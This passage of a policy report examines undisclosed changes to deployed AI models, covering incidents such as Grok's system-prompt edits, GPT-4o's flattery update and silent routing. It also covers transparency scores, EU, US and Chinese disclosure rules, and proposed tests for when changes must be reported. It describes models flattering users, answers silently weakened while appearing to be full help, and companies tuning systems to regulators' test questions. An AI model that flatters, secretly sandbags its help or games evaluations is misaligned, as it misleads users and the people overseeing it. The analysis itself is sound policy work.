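The index's average score in 2025 was 17 points lower than in 2024, though 4 points higher than in 2023. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and OpenAI's fell 14. Scores may have fallen partly because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to prepare Anthropic's report themselves.

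*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes several indicators that bear directly on hidden changes. They cover whether the developer publishes a change log, a policy on versions, the model's permitted and prohibited behaviours, and how much it has compressed the weights it serves to customers. Another covers whether the developer discloses the default system prompt for at least one channel through which people use the model. A developer could meet that standard by publishing the prompt of its main app while keeping those of its other products secret. No indicator is devoted to steering vectors or to switching between models.

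A total score is therefore only a rough guide to how a company would handle a change like Fable 5's. Most of the indicators concern other matters, including training data, energy use and staff. xAI scored among the lowest ever recorded even though it had begun publishing Grok's prompts. The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases them on models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced.

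The range of scores is more informative than the average. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM's customers are mainly other businesses, which may demand more documentation than the public does. Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy and research institute, concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a user's protection depends on which company made the product.

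### Changes that never became incidents

All the confirmed incidents left something users could notice. Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, Grok changed the subject to South Africa, and Codex named the wrong model in its logs. An instruction to recommend Alder kettles would leave no such clue, because the shopper would get a sensible answer about a real product.

Whenever conspicuous changes are easier to find than slight ones, the public record overrepresents them. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies made 100 hidden changes in a year, of which 20 produced absurd answers and 80 shifted answers slightly. If users discovered 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, the public would hear of 18 absurd changes and 4 slight ones. Absurd changes would make up more than 80% of the known cases but only 20% of all changes, and 78 changes would remain unknown.

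The monitoring described earlier provides some evidence of changes that news outlets never reported. Chauvin and colleagues matched one of the lasting changes they detected to a provider's public changelog. Most of the others may have been harmless technical updates. Their work shows that unannounced changes are fairly common, but not how many were meant to influence anyone.

Other facts have emerged only through leaks and lawsuits. Burtell and Mahmood cite a 200-page document on how Meta's chatbots should behave, which a whistleblower gave to Reuters in August 2025. It allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. According to the complaint in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but took no further action. In both cases the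 public learned how a company had set up its product only because somebody obtained internal information, though neither case involved a secret change to a released model.

The record is also biased against companies, because when a company announces a change and nobody objects, no one reports it as a disclosure scandal. Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 that it had loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards is one example, and there are probably many less notable ones. Nobody can therefore calculate from these incidents what share of changes companies disclose voluntarily.

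They do support the narrower conclusion that companies are often willing to explain a change, sometimes very well, once users have found its effects. Companies have been much less reliable at telling people beforehand, even when they planned the change and had no obvious need for secrecy. Promises helped only within their exact terms. OpenAI's pledge on model updates didn't clearly cover routing, and xAI's pledge to publish prompts didn't prevent old instructions from returning.

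The table groups the eight incidents by layer. The times run from the change to the company's first substantial explanation, except where nobody outside the company knows when the change began.

| Layer | Incident | Deliberate change or fault | Route of discovery | Time to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt (probable) | Gemini images, February 2024 | Deliberate, with an unintended extent | Users saw historically absurd pictures | About three weeks |
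| System prompt | Grok, February 2025 | Deliberate edit; xAI said it had not approved it | A user asked Grok to print its instructions | About a week at most after Grok 3's release |
| System prompt | Grok, May 2025 | Deliberate edit; xAI said it was unauthorised | Users and a reporter saw off-topic replies | Two days |
| Instructions loaded by other code | Grok, July 2025 | Fault, by xAI's account | Users saw antisemitic replies | Four days |
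| Fine-tune | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Deliberate update with an unintended effect | Users noticed flattery; OpenAI monitored feedback | Eight days for the full account |
| Routing | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Deliberate | A user examined technical data from the app | One day after discovery; start date unknown |
| Classifier and fallback | Codex, February 2026 | Deliberate safeguard, reportedly with a bug | A user read the tool's logs | Unclear; OpenAI planned to add notices |
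| Reasoning setting, stored reasoning and system prompt | Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Two deliberate changes with unwanted effects and one bug | Users reported worse results; Anthropic investigated | 50, 28 and 7 days for the full account; users got a notice of the reasoning setting at the time |

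## What existing rules and pending bills require

No law in force in December 2026 requires AI companies to tell the public every time they change how a released model behaves. Most AI transparency laws deal with how a company trained its model, whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, or whether people know they are talking to a machine. A few rules cover system prompts and filters, mostly by letting a regulator or a government customer see them. Older laws against misleading advertising probably protect consumers better than most laws written for AI.

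### The EU AI Act

Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, is the part of the European Union's AI Act that ordinary users are most likely to notice. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. A shop that puts the words "AI assistant" above its chat window has met the first duty, whatever its system prompt contains. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such a label did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

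Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of any AI system whose deceptive techniques distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies however the company produced the deception, so it covers every layer of the serving stack. But a regulator has to prove every part of the definition. An instruction to hide a medicine's side effects might qualify. A shopper who buys one brand of kettle when she would have preferred another has probably not suffered significant harm, and the Act's preamble treats ordinary, lawful advertising as acceptable.

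Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, companies that put general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on the EU market must keep a technical file up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give a shorter file to companies that build products on the model, so that those companies understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also publish a summary of the training data.

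Annexes XI and XII list what these files must contain, which is mostly information about how the developer built the model. Annex XI, for the authorities, includes training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise, so it covers a developer's own fine-tunes. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it also requires information on "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" and, where relevant, how the software components fit together. A classifier that switches on a steering vector could fall under the last item. Neither annex mentions system prompts or steering by name.

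The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply. It includes a standard documentation form, which marks whether each answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Developers use the form to describe the model's training, distribution and permitted uses, and to state whether they made it by modifying an older model. The form has no separate entry for system prompts or filters.

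Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to sending the AI Office a confidential report when they release a model with systemic risk. The report must explain how the developer intends the model to behave, list the topics on which the model should refuse requests, describe the safety measures and include the system prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

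This is the closest rule in force in the EU or the US to the confidential disclosure described earlier. Its main weakness is that developers mostly have to update the report only when a change undermines their case that the systemic risks are acceptable. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, so a steering vector that slanted election answers for millions of people might require an update, but the Alder instruction would not.

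### When a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could in theory acquire its own duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out that figure and the original is a model with systemic risk, it can use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

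Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model with 400 billion parameters on 1,000 example answers about kettles, each 500 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That makes 1.5 million tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 1.5 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about a millionth of the threshold. The Commission chose computing because it is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a fine-tune changes the advice people get. Even a shop that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own modification.

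The original developer doesn't benefit from the threshold in the same way, because the Commission generally treats a developer's later training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore has to keep the file up to date.

### Chatbots on platforms and in shops

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot when it is part of an online platform or search engine, as Grok is on X. Platforms must label advertisements when the user sees them and identify who paid. They must also explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must explain the design and logic of their algorithms to the European Commission when it asks. That duty is broad enough to cover prompts, steering and filters. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide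 turnover.

For a standalone chatbot, the outcome depends on whether the service counts as a search engine or a platform. A shop selling only its own stock is usually neither. EU consumer law fits the kettle case better because it bans showing search results without disclosing payments for higher ranking. It defines ranking by how prominently a seller presents a product, whatever technology the seller uses, so the ban could plausibly apply to an assistant that recommends Alder first.

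### What US agencies can ask their suppliers

The US government's most detailed disclosure rules apply to companies that sell to it. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The neutrality requirement bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." A supplier can therefore keep a slant if it makes the slant easy to see, which the order lets it do by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results.

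The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Every agency that buys a language model must request four things, none of which has to include the system prompt: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report biased answers.

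An agency may ask for more if it thinks its planned use requires it. The memo suggests requests for:

- system prompts, especially on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory;
- the types of answer that moderation and safety filters restrict;
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations;
- classifiers, prompts, fine-tunes and filters added by a supplier that didn't develop the model itself.

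The last item would apply to a deployer such as a shop as well as to the original developer, which few other AI rules do. The list doesn't mention steering vectors, but its items are only examples, so an agency could still ask about them. The memo also discourages agencies from demanding "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights." A supplier could argue that this protects the numbers in a steering vector or a PEFT file, but it would be harder to argue that it lets the supplier hide its use of one.

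These disclosures go to the agency, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. An agency that buys through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. The contract must make compliance a material condition, so the agency can terminate the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

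The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) shows how an agency can turn these suggestions into a contract clause. The supplier must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or moderation settings if they are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of answers the government uses. It must also describe, on request, the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. If it has modified another company's model, it must explain what it changed and what effect it expects. A supplier that doesn't fix a violation can lose payment or the contract.

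This clause covers changes a company makes to a model after the buyer has tested it, which a system card published at release does not. But it applies only to contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, it also excludes the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says the policy is hard to apply to research.

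### Misleading customers in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone. The test applies to every layer because it depends on what customers were led to believe.

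The Alder promotion closely matches a situation FTC staff described in 2023, when they wrote that people should know when an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. If the shop did business in the US, its one-line notice about partner brands would tell shoppers this, as long as they could easily see it.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is harder to apply to a hidden change that nobody paid for. If a developer promised political neutrality and then secretly applied a partisan steering vector, it would have made a false claim about its product. Without such a promise, it could argue that customers had no particular expectation. Publishing a model spec therefore gives the FTC promises to enforce, which may make cautious companies less willing to publish one.

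The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can obtain an order against the practice and then seek more than $50,000 for each later breach. In October 2026, it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Published reports do not connect the subpoenas to hidden modifications.

### California and New York

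California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, the developer must publish a report on its website. The report covers the model's intended uses, languages, types of output and general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

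The law requires large developers to explain, in the safety framework they publish, how they decide what counts as a substantial modification, but it sets no test of its own. A developer could reasonably decide that a new system prompt or filter doesn't qualify, and many of the changes behind the incidents of 2024 to 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was too minor to announce.

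SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether a large developer follows its own framework. The ban would not normally cover a false claim that a model has no political steering. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions.

California's training data law, AB 2013, which xAI is challenging, defines modification more broadly. It covers any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, expressly including the results of fine-tuning. It also applies to companies that modify someone else's model. A shop that trained its assistant on praise for Alder might have to publish a summary of those examples if the preference counted as a material change. The law would not require the shop to reveal what it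 was trying to achieve.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows SB 53, including the reports on new and substantially modified models. The version lawmakers first passed had a wider ban on misleading statements, which covered omissions from a developer's safety documents. A company would usually hide a modification by omission, but the original ban covered only documents about severe harm.

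### China's filings

China has required companies to file with the state for longer than the other jurisdictions have. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company must report changes to the filed details within ten working days. Applicants also submit their lists of blocked keywords and the questions they used to test what the model refuses.

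The regulator can therefore see a lot about a company's filters, while the public mostly gets the company's name, the filing number and a general description of the algorithm. The regulator also requires chatbots to follow the state's political line, so some of the restrictions companies report are ones it wants in place.

### Three bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set national transparency and auditing rules for the largest AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. One co-sponsor said serious AI incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

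Like SB 53, the bill would require a public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change to the model's deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Most hidden prompts and steering vectors would pose far less risk than that, and so would a restriction that makes the model less capable.

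The bill's rule on false statements is broader than California's. A developer could not knowingly "convey a false impression" in the required report about any subject the report has to cover, including the model's intended use and general restrictions. A report that listed three restrictions and left out a fourth might break this rule. The rule applies only to the report, so it would not cover a misleading launch post.

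The bill would also require some confidential disclosure. Developers could redact trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public version, but would have to send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Large developers would need an annual outside audit. The auditor could see unredacted records, but the developer could ban copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess their safeguards at least every six months. These inspections all concern catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found a political steering vector might have no reason to report it.

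The bill would prevent states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. It also lists what states could keep, including general consumer laws and rules for deployers, so a state could still require shops to label paid recommendations.

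The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a bipartisan bill also before the U.S. House of Representatives, focuses less on catastrophic risk. It would require developers to publish a model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations and "an overview of past edits to such model." It would cover models with more than 10 million monthly users, among others, and direct the FTC to write detailed rules within a year.

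That phrase could lead to a public change log, but the bill doesn't define an edit. A fine-tune clearly changes the model, but a developer could argue that system prompts and filters are outside the duty because they don't change the weights. The bill elsewhere mentions the model's "operations" and its guardrails, which would give the FTC some basis for including prompts and filters. An overview could also be very general. The bill allows redactions for security and safety but, unlike the FRONTIER Act, doesn't list trade secrets as a reason.

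A company that builds on another's model would have to disclose any significant change, retraining or adaptation, but only if it was itself large enough to be covered, and most such companies would not be.

The shopper would get the most from the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill for the U.S. House of Representatives by Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island. It would apply to companies whose consumer AI tools have more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to disclose when:

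- an answer mentions a product because of a commercial arrangement, even if the user didn't ask for a recommendation;
- such an arrangement influences general advice, including by leaving a brand out;
- a third party has provided or paid for a system prompt, a source the model consults or fine-tuning data under such an arrangement.

The third condition names particular layers, but the first two depend only on the reason for the answer, so the shop could not avoid them by replacing its Alder instruction with a steering vector or an adjustment to token scores. The notice would have to appear with or before the answer, in plain language and visible without scrolling. It would resemble the kind of notice that worked best in the persuasion experiments, although it would not show the actual instructions.

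Users could also ask whether a commercial arrangement had affected any answer they received. The company would have to keep an internal register of these arrangements and could not instruct its assistant to deny them. A customer could sue for actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. If the company acted wilfully or knowingly, a court could award up to three times that amount.

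The bill covers only arrangements with others, so it would not require disclosure from a shop that secretly favours its own brand of kettle or a developer that slants political answers out of conviction. Another proposal, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, would let citizens sue if a federal employee coerced an AI provider into limiting its answers in a way that violates the First Amendment, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It contains no duty to disclose the change, at least in Steptoe's summary, so a citizen might never learn that they had grounds to sue.

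None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treated a national standard as a possible result of the midterm elections. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

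| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has to tell whom | Layers it reaches | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Nobody; it bans harmful deception | Any | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Chatbot companies tell users it is AI | None | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 53, and the code | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers tell the AI Office and companies building on the model | Fine-tunes; also prompts and safeguards if the developer signed the safety chapter | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
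| M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | Suppliers tell federal agencies | Prompts, filters and fine-tunes, if the agency asks | Loss of the contract |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | In force | Companies tell customers, if silence would mislead them | Any | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers tell the public | Substantial modifications, by the developer's own criteria | $1 million per violation |
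| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's filing rules | In force | Chatbot companies tell the state | Filters and the general design | Warnings, fines or suspension |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers tell the public, the government and auditors | Changes that bear on catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation per day |
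| H.R. 8094 | Bill | Large developers tell the public and the FTC | Fine-tunes; others unclear | FTC penalties |
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | Bill | Consumer AI companies tell users | Any, if a commercial arrangement influences the answer | FTC penalties and private lawsuits |

### Fable 5's original restriction under the rules in force

The following is analysis. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the restriction.

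Section 5 of the FTC Act is the rule most likely to have required some notice to users. In its launch post, Anthropic named three subjects that its classifiers would look for and promised to tell users whenever an older model answered instead. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that the company would not silently weaken answers on a fourth subject. The omission was probably also material, since some researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 once they learned of the weakening. Claude's constitution would have strengthened the case under Section 5, because it commits Claude to either making a full effort or being open about falling short.

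Anthropic would have had a serious defence. Its promise about the older model was literally true, because the hidden restriction didn't use an older model. It had also described the restriction in the system card on the day of release, and it expected only 0.03% of traffic to be affected. But the FTC has long held that a disclosure where few customers will look doesn't correct a misleading impression in the main advertisement. Anthropic's disclosure was on page 13 of a 319-page document, where most people wouldn't look, though the machine-learning engineers concerned were perhaps more likely to. The FTC could plausibly have brought a case, but it would not have been certain to win.

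Even a successful case might not have led to a notice beside each weakened answer. A prominent sentence in the launch post could have been enough to correct the false impression, by warning that Fable 5 would silently give worse help with frontier AI development.

EU consumer law has a similar rule against omitting important information. But it protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would have helped a hobbyist more than the engineer at a rival laboratory.

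Other rules would have required Anthropic to tell someone other than the user. Article 53 required it to inform companies building on Fable 5 about the model's limitations, which include a deliberate weakening, though the system card may well have satisfied that duty. If Anthropic relied on the restriction to control a systemic risk, its confidential report to the AI Office should arguably have covered it too. But the risk of speeding up less careful developers doesn't clearly match any that the code names.

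If the Department of Energy had been using an Anthropic model under its new clause, the move to Fable 5 could have required advance notice, because the restriction was a safety policy that made some answers less accurate or useful. The clause would mostly not have covered the national laboratories, where staff are more likely to train large models.

SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a report on Fable 5 because it was a new frontier model, and the report had to include general restrictions on the model's use. It is unclear whether such restrictions are only rules for customers or also technical limits on the model's answers. Either way, Anthropic's system card described the restriction. If Anthropic had left it out of the system card too, California would have had an arguable case over the report, and the FTC would have had a much stronger one over the launch post.

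None of the remaining rules clearly gave users the right to know whether Anthropic had weakened an answer. Article 50 did not yet apply in June, and users already knew that Claude was an AI. Article 5(1)(a) would have required proof of significant harm. Executive Order 14319 deals with ideological bias, which nobody alleged here, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

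## Which changes a disclosure duty would have to cover

A broader law would have to define which changes companies must disclose, and that is hard to do clearly. The main obstacle is that, as Mowshowitz points out, every AI company already suppresses some answers invisibly through training. He asks how else models stay "fully asexual and not violent".

Developers train a model by rewarding some answers and not others, and they often don't know everything it has learned to avoid. They can't disclose what they don't know, so a duty could cover only changes that they made deliberately or found out about later. That would include a decision to train a model never to write erotica, but not accidental changes that the developer never discovered.

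The erotica case still differs from Fable 5's in what the user sees. Someone who is refused erotica can try another product, whereas an engineer under the June restriction would have received an answer that looked like full help. The difference isn't absolute, because a model may also write a tamer story than it could without telling the user.

A duty that covered only changes made after release wouldn't work either. It would exempt Fable 5's restriction, which was in place at release, but cover trivial later edits to the system prompt, such as moving a comma.

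### Five tests and the cases they get wrong

A disclosure duty could apply whenever a system departs from its developer's published spec. This would probably have covered the June restriction, but it would not cover a company without a spec, such as the kettle shop, and a developer could avoid it by publishing a vaguer spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec describes "the model, not the entire product," so a filter or a router might not count as a departure. The duty could also cover too much, because OpenAI usually writes its spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and a new model can depart from it simply because training hasn't caught up.

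Forethought proposes that companies disclose changes that they apply only to some users or requests. There is a good reason to single these out, because they are the hardest for outsiders to find. But OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users went to everyone, so this rule would not have covered it. The rule would also cover a change that makes an assistant add a helpline number when someone mentions suicide, and few people would want a formal notice about that.

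Another test is whether the company makes answers worse while appearing to help. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) rules this out for Claude. If the same standard applied to the company, it would cover the June restriction and the secret use of a cheaper model. It would miss the Alder instruction, because the shopper may get a well-written answer about a good kettle. The test also depends on intention, so it would miss Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, which made some answers worse by accident.

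The Alder case suggests asking whose interest the change serves. Anthropic's constitution lets deployers limit or adjust Claude's help but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. In its example, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. The airline may only want to stop passengers from treating a chatbot's remark as advice about delays, though out of context the instruction looks like withholding useful information.

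Outsiders often can't tell a company's motive, and a company may have several. Anthropic has given both a safety reason and a commercial one for the same safeguard, and a developer that slants political answers may believe that its users benefit. The AI Advertising Disclosure Act, the bill before the U.S. House, avoids this problem because it would apply when someone exchanged money, data, preferential access or something else of value to influence the answer. An investigator can look for such an exchange in a company's records. But the bill would not cover a political slant introduced without one.

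A regulator could ignore motives and measure how much a model's answers changed. Developers already do this before they release an update, but their tests sometimes miss problems. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's tests, and the company later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch." Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem, and discovered the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests after users had complained.

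### Why a list of techniques is easy to avoid

Several techniques can have the same effect on a model's behaviour, so a law that lists techniques could miss some changes. Lawmakers might still prefer a list, since a company knows whether it uses a steering vector. In the passage it withdrew, Anthropic listed three possible ways to weaken Fable 5's answers. When it wanted Opus 4.7 to write less, it used training, an instruction and changes to how the product displayed the model's thinking. If the law covered only steering vectors, the shop could adjust the token scores instead, and Alder's share of recommendations would still be 62%.

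One of OpenAI's promises has this weakness. The company says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. A steering vector could do that without a system message, although OpenAI might well agree that this would break the spirit of the promise.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose to combine techniques and effects. They would replace vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

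- A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or adds a dangerous ability. The developer would have to evaluate the model again in full.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold. The developer would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when a company changes a part of the serving stack around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier or the routing. The company would have to log the change within a set time.

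The component trigger is broad enough to cover the Alder instruction, and its breadth does little harm because it only requires a log entry. But the list of components leaves out model weights because the other two triggers are meant to cover them. The shop could fine-tune the preference into the model instead, which probably wouldn't set off either of those triggers.

Suppose the fixed set has 1,000 questions and one of them is about kettles. The fine-tune raises Alder's share on that question by 35 percentage points, from 27% to 62%. Averaged over the whole set, the change is 0.035 percentage points, which is too small for any sensible threshold to catch. An instruction to write shorter sentences would alter nearly all 1,000 answers and look far more serious.

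A better measurement would compare answers with the modification on and off, using only the requests the company meant to affect. Only companies can do this. Anthropic, for example, found the fault in Claude Code's prompt by removing lines and testing what each one did. For kettles, the result would be 35 points. For Fable 5's restriction, it would have been how much worse the weakened answers were, which Anthropic never published.

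Regulators and companies would still have to agree on what to measure. In the shop's case they could measure Alder's share of recommendations, and in the engineer's case they could test whether the code works, but people disagree about what a neutral answer on tax policy looks like. They would also have to agree on a baseline. If each update is compared only with the previous day's version, ten updates that each move answers by 1.5 points in the same direction would all stay under a two-point threshold but add up to 15 points. The comparison should therefore start from the last version the company disclosed.

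Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may tune their systems to the questions the regulator uses. They suggest changing the questions regularly and letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. They also want legal protection for testing in the public interest, because six of the nine developers they studied have terms of service that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in a way that could include it.

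### How drugmakers report changes

US drug regulation sorts changes by risk. A drugmaker has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every change to the conditions in an approved application, but how soon depends on the harm the change could do. The rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (NDA stands for new drug application), work as follows:

- A change with substantial potential to harm the drug's quality, strength or purity needs approval before the company sells the altered product. Most changes to the formula fall into this category, even if they affect only an inactive ingredient.
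- For a change with moderate potential for harm, such as some replacements of factory equipment, the company must file at least 30 days before it starts selling. The FDA can use that time to decide that the change needs approval after all.
- Certain changes can take effect as soon as the FDA receives the filing, including stronger warnings and stricter quality checks. If the FDA later rejects such a change, it can order the company to stop selling products made with it.
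- Minor changes, such as removing an ingredient that affects only the colour, go into an annual report with their dates and any test results.

An AI authority could use similar categories. A tone instruction could go into a periodic report, an emergency filter could take effect at once, and selectively weakening answers would require notice or approval.

Fable 5's original restriction shows why the category for immediate changes should be narrow. Anthropic presented the restriction as a safety measure, so it could have argued that the change should take effect immediately. Drugmakers are allowed to make immediate changes mainly to strengthen warnings or tighten product checks. A company that wanted to sell weaker tablets would first need approval for the new strength, however good its reason.

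Drugmakers must also promptly correct their advertising when a label changes. An equivalent rule would have required Anthropic to add frontier development to the restricted subjects listed in its launch post.

The rules also let a company get FDA approval in advance for the tests it will use on a type of change, which can move changes of that type to a lighter reporting category. The agency has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the modifications it plans and how it will develop, validate and implement them (FDA, 2024). The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A chatbot developer could similarly agree on a set of tests for prompt edits and then only log the edits that passed. This would save a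 lot of paperwork, but the length limit in Claude Code would have passed Anthropic's original tests.

The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. The FDA has already approved the drug, so it can compare a change with a fixed description. A general-purpose chatbot needs no approval before it goes on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours requiring approval for the most advanced AI models, lists steps that governments should pursue before they introduce such a requirement.

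Waiting periods would also work badly for AI. If a company made 40 changes a week and each had to wait 30 days, about 170 would be pending at any time, and later changes would often depend on earlier ones not yet cleared. Most prompt changes would therefore have to go into the lighter categories, and the authority would need a quick way to reclassify any that were put in the wrong category.

Finally, an AI company can change its product for one person, so a filing would have to specify who gets the change as well as what it does. A drugmaker, by contrast, normally sells the same tablet to every patient, and a laboratory can measure what is in it.

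### Timing, emergencies and experiments

Users benefit most from a notice that comes with the affected answer, while they can still discount the advice or look elsewhere. Developers can update a public log a few days later, as long as its entries are specific. Abraham and Bucknall count a change as disclosed only if the company links it to a named version and a date. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, so customers could learn very little from the name alone. Eight of the nine developers have public release notes, but only two expressly point out changes that affect safety.

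Companies should be able to make urgent repairs before disclosing them. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI changed the system prompt first and published its full account five days later. A rule that gave companies a week after a change to disclose it would not have delayed that repair.

The exemption would need limits, or companies could call almost any restriction an emergency. It could expire after 30 days unless the company made an ordinary filing, and it could cover only changes that visibly block an answer or restore an earlier version. Fable 5's June restriction would not have qualified, both because it was invisible and because Anthropic had built and tested prototypes before the launch.

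A disclosure duty is harder to apply to experiments such as A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. Telling people exactly what is different could change how they behave and spoil the comparison. The company could instead tell all users that they may receive test versions, let them opt out, and publish what it tested once the experiment ends. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in phase for some tests, which would avoid much of the problem.

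Extending this exemption to paid promotion or political persuasion would be risky. A test on 1% of a product's 100 million users reaches a million people, and if the tested version favours a candidate, the company has run a campaign regardless of what it learns.

### Deployers and open models

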